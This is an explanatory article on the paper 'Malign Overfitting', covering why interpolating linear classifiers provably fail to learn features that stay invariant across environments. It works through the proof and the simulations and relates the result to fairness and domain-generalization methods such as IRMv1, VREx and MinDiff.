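# "Malign Overfitting" by Wald, Yona, Shalit and Carmon: why classifiers that fit their training data perfectly can fail to learn invariance

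## Invariance, interpolation and the problem the paper set out to explain

*Malign Overfitting* (2022), by Yoav Wald, Gal Yona, Uri Shalit and Yair Carmon, is a theory paper in machine learning about classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples how to label new ones. It focuses on classifiers large enough to fit every training example correctly. A perfect fit often does no harm when new cases come from the same source as the training data. But users frequently want more, for example a classifier that works in a hospital that supplied none of that data, or one that makes its mistakes evenly across demographic groups. By 2022 several research teams had found that common techniques for achieving these goals stop working in very large models, and the four authors set out to prove why.

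Wald, Yona, Shalit and Carmon presented "Malign Overfitting" at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022 and at the ICLR conference in 2023, according to ML Anthology's page *Shalit, Uri*. The arXiv preprint is subtitled "Interpolation Can Provably Preclude Invariance", while the ICLR page for *Malign Overfitting* has "Interpolation and Invariance are Fundamentally at Odds". The authors show that some classifiers in their setting both fit the training data perfectly and are invariant, but that no procedure can reliably find them from the data. The preprint's subtitle is less likely to mislead, because the conference subtitle can be read to mean that no such classifiers exist.

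### X-rays and loans

Chest X-rays contain traces of the hospital where they were taken. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes two ways in which these traces might reveal a diagnosis. A hospital may keep one machine in its COVID-19 ward, so that the machine's signature on the image predicts the disease, or the sickest patients may be X-rayed lying down and the others standing. A classifier that relies on such cues will do well at the hospital where it was trained and badly elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, assembled 158,323 radiographs from three institutions to test how well pneumonia classifiers work across hospitals. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that their models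 lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from new hospital systems.

*Malign Overfitting* would call each hospital an environment, meaning a source of data with its own link between certain features and the label. A core feature has the same link to the label in every environment, as the appearance of diseased lung tissue should. A spurious feature, such as the machine's signature, has a link that changes between environments.

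The second case is a lender that uses a classifier to decide who gets a loan. A false negative is an applicant the classifier rejects who would have repaid. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a criterion called Equal Opportunity, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. This means that false negative rates must be equal across groups. The criterion does not restrict decisions about applicants who would default.

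The fairness problem has the same form as the X-ray problem, with demographic groups in place of hospitals. Both require some aspect of the classifier's behaviour to stay fixed when the environment changes, which the literature calls invariance. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) likewise offers a single invariant-learning framework for fairness problems and for ordinary machine learning.

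In the simple model that Wald and colleagues study, the two requirements become literally the same equation. An input with label $y$ (either +1 or −1) from environment $e$ is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions:

$$x = y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta_e\,\mu_s + \text{noise}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the core direction and $\mu_s$ the spurious direction, at right angles to it. The number $\theta_e$, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly and with which sign the spurious feature goes along with the label in that environment. A linear classifier has a vector of weights $w$, takes the inner product of $w$ with the input, and reads the label off the sign. Among inputs whose true label is positive, the average score is

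$$\langle w,\mu_c\rangle + \theta_e\,\langle w,\mu_s\rangle$$

The noise is the same everywhere, so for a given $w$ the false negative rate depends only on this average. Two groups with different values of $\theta$ therefore have equal false negative rates only if $\langle w,\mu_s\rangle = 0$, which means the classifier ignores the spurious feature. The hospital also needs this, since a new hospital could have any value of $\theta$. An appendix to the paper derives the same equation from several other criteria in the literature.

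The paper does not treat fairness and robustness as competing goals, though the authors say that outside the model the two applications need specialized methods. Satisfying the equation is not enough, because a lender that approves everyone satisfies it with a false negative rate of zero in every group. The aim is a classifier that ignores the spurious feature and still predicts well from the core one. The training procedure may use labels showing which environment each example came from, but the finished classifier gets no such label, because data from a new hospital would not have one.

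### Invariance as a causal idea

The invariance approach draws heavily on causal inference, where a relation between cause and effect is stable if it survives a change of circumstances. Shalit's home page lists bringing such ideas into mainstream machine learning as one of his three research threads, alongside healthcare and methods for estimating causal effects. He was at the Technion when the paper came out. He has been an associate professor at Tel Aviv University since 2024, according to the university's page *Prof. Uri Shalit*, and is also a visiting research scientist at Google.

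The closest forerunner is *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021), which Wald and Shalit wrote with Amir Feder and Daniel Greenfeld. It starts from calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If 85% of the patients to whom a classifier assigns a 0.9 probability of illness are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier is probably relying on a feature whose relationship to illness differs between the two. The paper's running example is lung cancer, where smoking is a cause, infections visible on the X-ray are a stable symptom, and the marks that technicians put on the film are spurious. For a class of linear models with Gaussian data, the paper proves that a classifier must put zero weight on every spurious feature if it is calibrated on sufficiently varied environments that number more than twice the spurious features.

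That guarantee assumes access to the true distribution of each environment, as if the training data were unlimited. *Malign Overfitting* studies the case where data are scarce relative to the size of the model, and the guarantee can fail.

In later work, *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) point out that stability across environments is hard and sometimes infeasible to achieve, and that a diagnostic system with a steady 60% accuracy in every patient population may be of no practical use. Their predictor outputs a set of possible labels instead of one. The goal is a small set that contains the right label often enough in as many environments as possible.

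### Why a perfect fit looked harmless

A model is overparameterized when it has many more parameters than there are training examples. In the linear model above, this means the input dimension $d$ is much larger than the number of examples $N$. Such a model can usually interpolate, meaning that it fits every training example, including mislabelled or unusual ones. The usual way to train it is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average loss on the training data. ERM is one example of a learning rule, which is any procedure, possibly with random steps, that turns training data into a classifier.

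Large neural networks often interpolate their training data, noise included, and still predict well, despite the textbook warning that a model flexible enough to fit the noise will predict badly. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Much of the early theory, such as *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), dealt with regression. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, worked out when it can occur in linear classification, for data similar to those in *Malign Overfitting*. Roughly, in a space of very many dimensions, the noise in one example is almost at right angles to the noise in every other. A model can therefore fit an awkward example by adding a component along that example's noise, which hardly affects its other predictions.

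If interpolation does not reduce accuracy, perhaps it does not reduce robustness or fairness either. An engineer could then keep the large model and add an invariance penalty, a term in the training loss that grows when the model behaves differently across environments. Other researchers tried to design new interpolating rules that would favour robust or fair solutions.

Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, argued that we should not expect benign overfitting in general, even in linear regression. More importantly, "benign" refers to performance on new data from the same distribution as the training data, where a spurious feature can help. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) has since proved a trade-off in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on such data. We therefore can't tell much about what the classifier has learned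 from its accuracy at the home hospital.

### Penalties that stopped working

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020; published at ICLR 2021) reported the broadest test of invariance methods. Domain generalization is the task of training on several environments and predicting in an unseen one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test bed with seven image datasets, gave nine algorithms the same networks and tuning budget, and trained 45,900 neural networks. Under each of three ways of choosing the final model, no method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. With the most ordinary choice, tuning on held-out data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% and the best competitor 67.2%.

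The benchmark establishes that the methods disappointed but leaves the cause open, so it is not direct evidence about interpolation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz emphasize how to tune a model without data from the target environment. In Colored MNIST, one of their datasets, the colour of handwritten digits predicts the label differently in each environment. Invariant Risk Minimization, a well-known invariance method, reached 70.2% on it against ERM's 58.5% when the tuning used data from the test environment. With ordinary tuning, both scored about 52%. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) later offered nearly the opposite diagnosis from overfitting, arguing that penalties make the model fit its training data worse and that this hurts more than the penalties help.

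Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, came much closer to finding a cause. They examined MinDiff, a penalty in Google's TensorFlow toolkit that pushes a model towards equal false negative rates. One task was to tell blond from non-blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which only 6% of the blond people are men. They trained the same network at different widths, with and without the penalty, and measured the gap in false negative rate between blond men and blond women on test images.

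| Network width | Large enough to interpolate | Gap without penalty (points) | Gap with strongest penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| 7 | no | 47.4 | 43.1 |
| 9 | no | 44.8 | 42.4 |
| 13 | yes | 42.8 | 43.1 |
| 19 | yes | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| 55 | yes | 44.1 | 41.9 |
| 64 | yes | 42.5 | 41.6 |

A model that labels every training example correctly has no false negatives in any group, so its gap on the training data is zero and the penalty has nothing left to correct. In the large CelebA models, this happened after about 20,000 of 48,000 training steps, but the gap on new images remained just as wide. Veldanda and colleagues call this an "illusion of fairness".

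The results match the explanation only roughly. The penalty clearly helps only at width 5. At width 9, where the model is still too small to interpolate, the penalty closes the gap by about as much as it does at width 19, so on this dataset the effect fades before the model reaches a perfect fit. Small and large models differ more sharply on the second dataset, Waterbirds. *FRAPPE* (2023) later reported the same pattern when only a tiny part of the data had group labels. The gap vanished on the training set while it kept growing on the test set.

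### Memorizing the minority

A third line of evidence concerns reweighting, which gives examples from small groups more weight in the training loss. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested it on CelebA and Waterbirds. Waterbirds consists of pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, with most birds on the matching background. The measure was worst-group error, the error rate in whichever combination of label and spurious attribute comes out worst. (Many papers report the complement, worst-group accuracy.)

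On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% on test data. Networks large enough to interpolate had zero training error and a worst-group test error above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, and no interpolating model did better than 42.4%. Average error improved with size. These results are all for reweighted training. Plain ERM did badly on the worst group at every size, so size alone does not explain the failure, but increasing it cancels the benefit of reweighting.

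Sagawa and colleagues then looked for the reason in artificial data. When they replaced the spurious feature with noise, or made the groups equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group. Their explanation is based on how much a model has to memorize. A model that relies on the background gets nearly all the typical pictures right and must memorize only the few water birds on land. If the bird itself is the noisier cue, a model that relies on it must memorize a fixed share of the whole dataset. Memorizing more examples requires larger weights, and standard training favors the solution with the smallest weights, so the trained model relies on the background.

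They proved a version of this for the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training example. Under their assumptions, which include a majority of at least 2,000 in every 2,001 examples, its worst-group error is at least two thirds once there are enough noise dimensions. A reweighted model without the noise dimensions can keep that error below one quarter. The proof also shows that reweighting fails because, once a linear model can separate the training data, standard training with a vanishing amount of regularization converges to the maximum-margin classifier whatever the weights on the examples.

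### What the theory left open

The maximum-margin theorem and the negative results for importance weighting, the family that includes reweighting, covered only particular learning rules and did not rule out a better one. Some of the many classifiers that fit the training data might well be invariant, and a suitable procedure could perhaps find them. Kini and colleagues had proposed group-sensitive training for overparameterized models in 2021, and Lu and colleagues proposed a method called importance tempering in 2022.

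Sagawa and colleagues had also given some reason for optimism. They discarded majority examples until the groups were equal in size, which left 3.4% of the CelebA data. A large network trained on this subset reached a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than any small network trained on all the data. The large network was still overparameterized, but it only had to fit the subset, so the experiment does not show that a model can fit all the data and remain robust.

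Existing theory also left open whether any interpolating rule could learn invariance from a limited sample. Wald and colleagues note that most guarantees for invariant learning assumed infinite training data, and the few for finite samples did not cover overparameterized models. For a simple linear model in high dimensions, they prove that no rule can reliably learn invariance from a limited sample if it always leaves some margin around its training examples.

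## Why an interpolating learning rule cannot find the invariant classifier

The proof uses the linear model described above, with equally likely labels and Gaussian noise. An input with label $y$ then follows the distribution

$$x \sim N(y\mu_c + y\theta\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is independent across the $d$ dimensions, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each, so a typical noise vector has length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The core direction $\mu_c$ has length $r_c$ and the spurious direction $\mu_s$ has length $r_s$. These lengths measure the strength of the two signals. A learning rule gets $N_1$ examples from a majority environment with $\theta_1 = 1$ and $N_2$ examples from a minority environment with a different value $\theta_2$. The total number of examples, $N$, is much smaller than $d$.

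The score of a linear classifier $w$ is then Gaussian too, which gives an exact formula for its error in any environment:

$$\text{error}_\theta(w) = Q\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\mu_c\rangle + \theta\,\langle w,\mu_s\rangle}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

$Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The robust error is the largest value of this formula as $\theta$ runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that the core term, $\langle w,\mu_c\rangle/(\sigma\lVert w\rVert)$, equals 2. The error then depends on the spurious term, $\langle w,\mu_s\rangle/(\sigma\lVert w\rVert)$, as follows:

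| Spurious term | Error at θ = 1 | Error at θ = 0 | Error at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.00003% | 2.3% | 84% |

A developer who tested only at $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = 0$ would prefer the classifier with a spurious term of 2 to the invariant one, even though the former does no better than chance at $\theta = -1$. In general, the robust error is at least one half whenever the spurious term is as large as the core term. The proof shows that interpolation forces the spurious term to be that large.

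Interpolation also needs a precise measure. The normalized margin of $w$ is

$$\min_i \frac{y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert\,\sigma\sqrt{d}}$$

A positive value means $w$ labels every training example correctly. Dividing by $\lVert w\rVert$ removes the effect of rescaling the weights, and dividing by $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ expresses the distance to the boundary as a fraction of a typical input's length.

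### Several criteria, one equation

Other definitions of invariance lead to the same equation as equal false negative rates, $\langle w,\mu_s\rangle = 0$. The derivations in an appendix by Wald and colleagues all depend on the average score among positive examples, $m_\theta = \langle w,\mu_c\rangle + \theta\langle w,\mu_s\rangle$.

Equal Opportunity requires equal false negative rates across environments, and Equalized Odds also requires equal false positive rates. The model is symmetric in the two labels, so the two rates are equal within each environment, and any classifier that satisfies Equal Opportunity also satisfies Equalized Odds.

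By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an input with score $s$ has a positive label are $2m_\theta s/(\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2)$. If $m_\theta$ differs between two environments, no single mapping from scores to probabilities can be calibrated in both.

The training method VREx (variance risk extrapolation) penalizes differences in average loss between environments. With the usual logistic loss, the average loss always falls as $m_\theta$ rises, so two environments have equal losses only if they have equal values of $m_\theta$.

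All three criteria therefore require $m_{\theta_1} = m_{\theta_2}$. Since $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ differ, that means $\langle w,\mu_s\rangle = 0$.

### The theorem

Take any sample sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$ above 65, any margin $\gamma$ up to $1/(4\sqrt{N})$ and any target error $\varepsilon$ above zero. Let $\theta_1 = 1$ and let $\theta_2$ satisfy

$$\theta_2 > -\frac{N_1\gamma}{\sqrt{288\,N_2}}$$

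Wald and colleagues prove that there are then values of $r_c$, $r_s$, $\sigma$ and $d$ for which the following statements hold, each with probability at least 99%:

1. Invariance is attainable. An algorithm that the authors construct, which does not interpolate, finds a classifier with robust error below $\varepsilon$.
2. Interpolation is attainable. The plain average of the vectors $y_i x_i$ separates the training data with a normalized margin above $1/(4\sqrt{N})$.
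3. Interpolation precludes invariance. If a learning rule produces a classifier that separates the training data with normalized margin $\gamma$, that classifier has a robust error of at least one half.

The third statement assumes that the directions $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random. Every direction is equally likely for $\mu_c$, every direction perpendicular to it is equally likely for $\mu_s$, and the rule has no information about either except the training data. Some assumption like this is necessary because, for any fixed $\mu_c$, a rule that always outputs $\mu_c$ regardless of the data would succeed by luck.

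A rule that doesn't have to fit every training example can learn a nearly perfect invariant classifier from the same sample. This is essential to the result, since the interpolating rules might otherwise be failing only because the sample is too small for any rule to learn the core feature.

This theorem covers every interpolating rule that leaves the required margin, including rules that use randomness, weight the environments differently or add a fairness penalty. The earlier result by Sagawa and colleagues covered only the maximum-margin classifier. In the problems the theorem describes, a better way of choosing among the interpolating classifiers cannot help find the invariant classifier.

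### How the proof works

It is convenient to choose units in which a typical noise vector has length 1, and to scale $w$ to length 1 as well. Any classifier can then be written as

$$w = \sum_i \beta_i\, y_i x_i + v$$

where the $\beta_i$ are numbers, one per training example, and $v$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs.

The vector $v$ has no effect on the training scores. It could matter on new data if it lined up with $\mu_c$ or against $\mu_s$. But the training data contain no information about the direction of the parts of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ that lie outside the span of the training inputs (the set of all their weighted sums). Given the data, all such directions are equally likely, so any choice of $v$ is a guess. In about $d - N$ dimensions, a guessed direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the true one, with an inner product of order $1/\sqrt{d-N}$ for vectors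 of length 1, so $v$ makes no practical difference when $d$ is large enough.

That leaves the weighted sum of training examples. As in benign overfitting, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. In a million dimensions, for instance, the inner product of two noise vectors of length 1 is typically about 0.001. When $w$ scores training example $i$, nearly all of the score therefore comes from that example's own term:

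$$y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle \approx \beta_i$$

A margin of $\gamma$ thus requires every $\beta_i$ to be at least about $\gamma$. This step depends on interpolation, because a rule that may get some examples wrong can give them zero or negative coefficients.

The sum of the majority environment's coefficients, $B_1$, is therefore at least roughly $N_1\gamma$. The full proof accounts for the small overlaps between examples and guarantees that $B_1$ is at least $N_1\gamma/4$.

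But the vector $y_i x_i$ is $\mu_c + \theta\mu_s$ plus noise, so including an example also means including its share of the spurious direction. The noise parts point in unrelated directions and have almost no effect on new inputs. The signal parts all lie along the same two directions and accumulate. With $B_2$ for the sum of the minority environment's coefficients,

$$\langle w,\mu_c\rangle \approx r_c^2\,(B_1 + B_2), \qquad \langle w,\mu_s\rangle \approx r_s^2\,(B_1 + \theta_2 B_2)$$

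The only way to reduce the spurious part relative to the core part is to make $B_2$ large, but the length of $w$ limits $B_2$. Because the examples are nearly perpendicular, the squares of the coefficients add up to at most about 1, so $B_2$ is at most about $\sqrt{N_2}$. Since $B_1$ is also bounded from below, a sufficiently strong spurious signal makes $\langle w,\mu_s\rangle$ at least as large as $\langle w,\mu_c\rangle$. The classifier is then wrong at least half the time at $\theta = -1$.

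The same reasoning explains why simple averaging interpolates. Averaging gives every example the same coefficient, which is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ once $w$ has length 1, so the margin is also about $1/\sqrt{N}$. No rule can achieve a much larger margin when the signals are weak, because a margin of $\gamma$ needs $N$ coefficients of about size $\gamma$, and the sum of their squares, about $N\gamma^2$, can't exceed about 1. The theorem's upper limit for $\gamma$ is about a quarter of the widest possible margin.

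### Invariant interpolators exist, but the data do not identify them

The simplest invariant interpolator is the vector $\mu_c$. It is invariant because it is perpendicular to $\mu_s$. It interpolates when $d$ is large because only a tiny fraction of the noise vector lies along any single direction, so the core signal is larger than the noise along $\mu_c$ on every training example. Wald and colleagues plot another invariant interpolator in an appendix.

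A classifier with a wider margin is easy to construct by hand. Averaging the vectors $y_i x_i$ and subtracting the average's component along $\mu_s$ gives a classifier with no spurious component. It still contains each example's own noise, which made the average fit the data, so it interpolates with nearly the same margin as the average.

The subtraction requires $\mu_s$, which a learning rule can only estimate from the training examples. The obvious estimate is the difference between the two environments' averages, since the core parts cancel and a multiple of $\mu_s$ remains. However, this estimate also contains noise from the same examples that the classifier has to fit. A rule can make $w$ exactly perpendicular to the estimate by slightly increasing the coefficients of the minority examples. The fitted noise then offsets the spurious signal within the training sample, but the true quantity,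 $r_s^2(B_1 + \theta_2 B_2)$, hardly changes, so the classifier appears invariant on the training data while still relying on the spurious feature.

In their 2022 workshop abstract, Wald and colleagues wrote that any interpolating "classifier" with nonzero margin fails to be invariant, which is false if taken literally. In the ICLR abstract, they changed "classifier" to "learning rule", which matches what they prove.

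### How demanding the conditions are

The theorem says that suitable values of the parameters exist. The detailed version of the proof specifies what is suitable, and the main requirement concerns the relative strength of the two signals:

$$r_s^2 \ \ge\ 32\,r_c^2\,\Bigl(1 + \frac{\sqrt{N_2}}{\gamma N_1}\Bigr)$$

Both signals must also be weak compared with the noise, so that the examples stay nearly perpendicular, and $d$ must be large enough.

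With 800 majority and 100 minority examples, the largest margin the theorem allows is $\gamma = 1/(4\sqrt{900}) = 1/120$. At that margin, $N_1\gamma$ is about 6.7 and $\sqrt{288 N_2}$ is about 170, so $\theta_2$ must be above −0.039. The ratio of squared signals must be at least $32 \times 2.5 = 80$, so the spurious signal must be at least about 9 times as strong as the core signal. The table repeats the calculation for other cases. These figures come from putting numbers into the paper's formulas and are not results from the paper.

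| Majority examples | Minority examples | Margin γ | θ₂ must be above | Spurious signal relative to core, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 100 | 1/120 | −0.039 | 8.9 times |
| 800 | 100 | 1/1,200 | −0.0039 | 22.6 times |
| 80,000 | 100 | 1/1,132 | −0.42 | 6.0 times |
| 460,900 | 100 | 1/2,716 | −1 | 5.8 times |

The case of 800 and 100 examples with the smaller margin helps explain the phrase "arbitrarily small margin" in the ICLR abstract. The theorem holds for any positive margin, but the problem is chosen to suit that margin, and a smaller margin requires a stronger spurious signal. For a fixed dataset, the proof no longer applies below some margin.

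The restriction on $\theta_2$ is necessary because, without it, an interpolating rule can be invariant. Suppose the spurious link reverses completely in the minority environment, so that $\theta_2 = -1$, and a rule gives each of the 100 minority examples eight times the weight of each of the 800 majority examples. The majority contributes 800 units of the spurious direction and the minority contributes −800, so they cancel, while the core contributions add up to 1,600 units. Every coefficient is positive, and the margin is about $1/\sqrt{800 + 64 \times 100} \approx 0.012$, above the required 0.0083. The rule therefore interpolates and is invariant.

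Still, the constants in the proof look loose. If the noise vectors were exactly perpendicular and the signals contributed negligibly to the training scores, then with 800 and 100 examples, complete cancellation at a margin of 1/120 would become possible only when $\theta_2$ fell to about −0.69. The theorem gives no guarantee for $\theta_2$ between −0.69 and −0.039, but by the same reasoning interpolating rules probably still fail there if the spurious signal is strong enough. At $\theta_2 = 0$, a spurious signal about 1.6 times the core signal would be enough to make them fail under these idealized assumptions, while the proof requires 9 times.

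Even at its largest margin, the theorem requires about 4,600 majority examples per minority example to cover every possible $\theta_2$, including complete reversal. The earlier theorem by Sagawa and colleagues also requires an extreme imbalance, at least 2,000 to 1, for minority groups in which the spurious cue points the wrong way ($\theta_2 = -1$). Neither theorem directly covers a fully reversed cue with a more ordinary imbalance of, say, 20 to 1.

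### What else the theorem assumes

The negative result is stronger because interpolating rules fail even when they can use environment labels during training. If the finished classifier also had these labels, it could apply different weights in each known environment, and a single $w$ would no longer have to work everywhere.

The assumption that nothing is known in advance about $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ is probably the easiest to avoid in practice. For example, a radiologist who knows that technicians' marks appear in the corner of an X-ray can crop the corner. Cropping uses information about the spurious direction that did not come from the training examples, so the argument about guessing no longer applies in the same form.

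The classifiers are also linear, while the experiments that motivated the paper used neural networks. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* extends a linear analysis of spurious features to overparameterized non-linear models. Its results cover only ordinary training (ERM), so they do not extend the statement about every interpolating rule to neural networks.

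## What the result means for robust and fair training methods

The theorem applies to a method with an invariance penalty only if the method interpolates. The penalty competes with the training loss, so it could in principle keep a model from fitting the examples that are hardest to fit, and the theorem would then not apply. Wald and colleagues acknowledge this gap. To connect the theorem to methods in use, they had to show that those methods fit the training data perfectly and leave a reasonable margin. They give a proof for one well-known penalty and simulations for several.

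### Why the IRMv1 penalty favours a wide margin

Invariant Risk Minimization looks for a model whose final classifier is optimal in every environment at once. Its usual practical version, IRMv1, multiplies all the scores by a number $v$ and checks whether moving $v$ away from 1 would lower the loss in any environment. If a classifier is overconfident in one hospital, for example, smaller scores would lower that hospital's loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $v$ is not zero. IRMv1 penalizes the size of these derivatives:

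$$L(w) + \lambda_1\sum_e \left|\frac{d}{dv}L_e(v\,w)\right|_{v=1} + \lambda_2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on all the training data, $L_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and the last term is ordinary weight regularization.

Suppose that $w$ labels every training example correctly, and let $s = y\langle w,x\rangle$ be an example's score in the correct direction. With the logistic loss, the example contributes $-s/(1+e^s)$ to its environment's derivative. The size of this contribution is about 0.27 at $s=1$, 0.03 at $s=5$ and 0.0005 at $s=10$. Multiplying the weights by a large number therefore brings both the loss and the penalty close to zero. This is true of every classifier that separates the data, whether or not it uses the spurious feature.

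Earlier researchers had noticed that IRMv1 cannot distinguish between solutions with zero loss. Wald and colleagues asked which of these solutions it tends to select, because their theorem might not cover one with a very small margin. Their Claim 1 shows that, for linear models on separable data, the direction of the IRMv1 solution can converge only to the maximum-margin classifier as the weight regularization $\lambda_2$ goes to zero. The claim does not need Gaussian data and allows any number of environments, but the loss must fall off exponentially, as the logistic loss does.

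The proof has three steps:

1. The weights grow without limit. Only then can the loss and the penalty both approach zero, and the cost of large weights vanishes with $\lambda_2$.
2. Among long weight vectors of equal length, a wider margin gives a lower loss and a lower penalty. Suppose one direction leaves the nearest example 0.02 from the boundary and another leaves it 0.01 away. At length 1,000, the nearest examples have scores of 20 and 10. Their losses differ by a factor of about 22,000, and their contributions to the penalty by a factor of about 11,000. At such lengths the nearest examples dominate both sums.
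3. A direction with less than the maximum margin eventually does worse than one with a wider margin, so it cannot be the limit.

In the theorem's setting, the maximum-margin classifier has a margin at least as wide as that of the classifier formed by averaging the examples, so the negative result applies to it.

Claim 1 describes exact minimizers, which training may not reach. The penalty makes the objective non-convex, and the known techniques for predicting where gradient descent ends up do not carry over. Wald and colleagues therefore also trained IRMv1 and VREx on simulated data without weight regularization, and both came very close to the maximum-margin classifier.

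### What happened in the simulation

In their main simulation, Wald and colleagues compared ERM with five methods for robustness or invariance: IRMv1, VREx, MMD, CORAL and GroupDRO. MMD and CORAL penalize differences between the environments' feature distributions, while GroupDRO minimizes the loss in the environment where it is highest. They also ran their own two-phase algorithm, which fits a classifier to each environment and then combines the classifiers using held-out data.

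They drew 800 examples from an environment with $\theta_1=1$ and 100 from one with $\theta_2=0$, and repeated the experiment with 15 random seeds. The core signal had length $r_c=1$ and the spurious signal $r_s=2$. (The paper's text uses $r_c$ for both, but an appendix plot of the same kind of data labels them correctly.) As they increased the dimension $d$, they adjusted the noise so that $(r_c/\sigma)^2$ grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d/N}$, which kept the problem in the range where benign overfitting occurs.

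At low $d$, the invariance methods had clearly better robust accuracy than ERM. As $d$ grew, every method except the two-phase algorithm reached perfect training accuracy, and the advantage over ERM faded. IRMv1 became practically indistinguishable from ERM. The two-phase algorithm still learned robust classifiers at high $d$.

MMD and CORAL also failed. They do not maximize the margin, but they still separated the training data with a margin that did not vanish. Their penalties compare distributions, so a classifier can label every training example correctly without bringing the penalties to zero. The methods probably failed because the classifier uses the noise in its training examples to make the environments look alike, as in the previous section's example of subtracting an estimated spurious direction.

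The simulation does not meet the theorem's conditions, because its squared spurious signal is only 4 times the squared core signal and the theorem requires a ratio of at least 80 for these sample sizes. The simulation's ratio does exceed what the previous section's idealized calculation requires at $\theta_2=0$ and a margin of 1/120. The simulation therefore extends the theorem's prediction to a milder problem.

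Wald and colleagues also ran the simulation with $\theta_2=-1/2$, which breaks a second condition, since the theorem requires $\theta_2$ above −0.039 for these sample sizes. The idealized calculation no longer rules out every interpolating rule here, because a rule could weight the minority examples heavily enough to do better than chance. It does still predict failure for the maximum-margin classifier, which under the same assumptions gives all 900 examples equal coefficients. The ratio of its spurious term to its core term is

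$$\frac{r_s^2\,(N_1+\theta_2N_2)}{r_c^2\,(N_1+N_2)}$$

This ratio is about 3.6 at $\theta_2=0$ and 3.3 at $\theta_2=-1/2$, and a ratio of 1 is enough to raise the robust error to one half. Some other interpolating rule might succeed, so the second run tests only particular methods.

Once a model fits its training data perfectly, a low penalty on that data is weak evidence of invariance. Veldanda and colleagues found the same for MinDiff. Researchers still use such penalties, sometimes combined with other methods. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained image and text classifiers with IRM and VREx-style penalties, then replaced the last layer with one fitted to held-out data balanced across groups. Average worst-group accuracy rose to 87.0%, from 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. This gain came from the whole procedure, so it does not show that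 the penalties work by themselves.

### When more parameters help

Several theoretical papers seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, list *Malign Overfitting* among the analyses that conflict with practitioners' reports that larger networks do better on shifted data. They study regression with a random-feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer stays random. At test time, each input $x$ becomes $x+\delta$, where the shift $\delta$ is independent of $x$. Their example is predicting men's weight from their height in a country where men are taller than in the training data but the relationship between height and weight is the same.

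Under the conditions for benign overfitting, the model's excess error provably vanishes on the original distribution but not on the shifted one. In this setting, adding parameters or averaging several independently trained models reduces the error on shifted data. The extra error comes from noise that the model fit in training. More dimensions make the noise in different examples closer to perpendicular, so it interferes less with new predictions.

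More dimensions have the same effect on the noise in the model of Wald and colleagues, but the failure there comes from the accumulated spurious signal, not from the noise. The relationship between input and label also changes. In their model, the log-odds of a positive label for an input $x$ are

$$\frac{2\,\langle \mu_c+\theta\mu_s,\,x\rangle}{\sigma^2}$$

The same X-ray can therefore correspond to different probabilities of disease in two hospitals. Hao and colleagues assume this kind of change does not occur, so the two results are compatible.

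Overfitting can do harm even when the relationship between input and label is fixed. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, study data that vary strongly in a few major directions and weakly in many minor ones. An interpolating model stores most of the fitted noise in the minor directions. This does little harm if new data vary no more in those directions than the training data did. If they vary much more, the noise affects predictions, and in some cases the excess error of ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) falls no faster than $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ examples. Principal component regression, which keeps only the major directions, achieves a rate of $1/n$ if the true signal lies mostly in those directions.

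"Robustness" can also mean resistance to small changes in an input. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) measure it by the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They prove that, with noisy labels and suitably spread-out data, an interpolating classifier with about as many parameters as training examples must be unstable. High stability requires on the order of $n\cdot d$ parameters, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with about 3,000 pixel values each, that would be around 150 million parameters, or fewer if the images vary in fewer dimensions.

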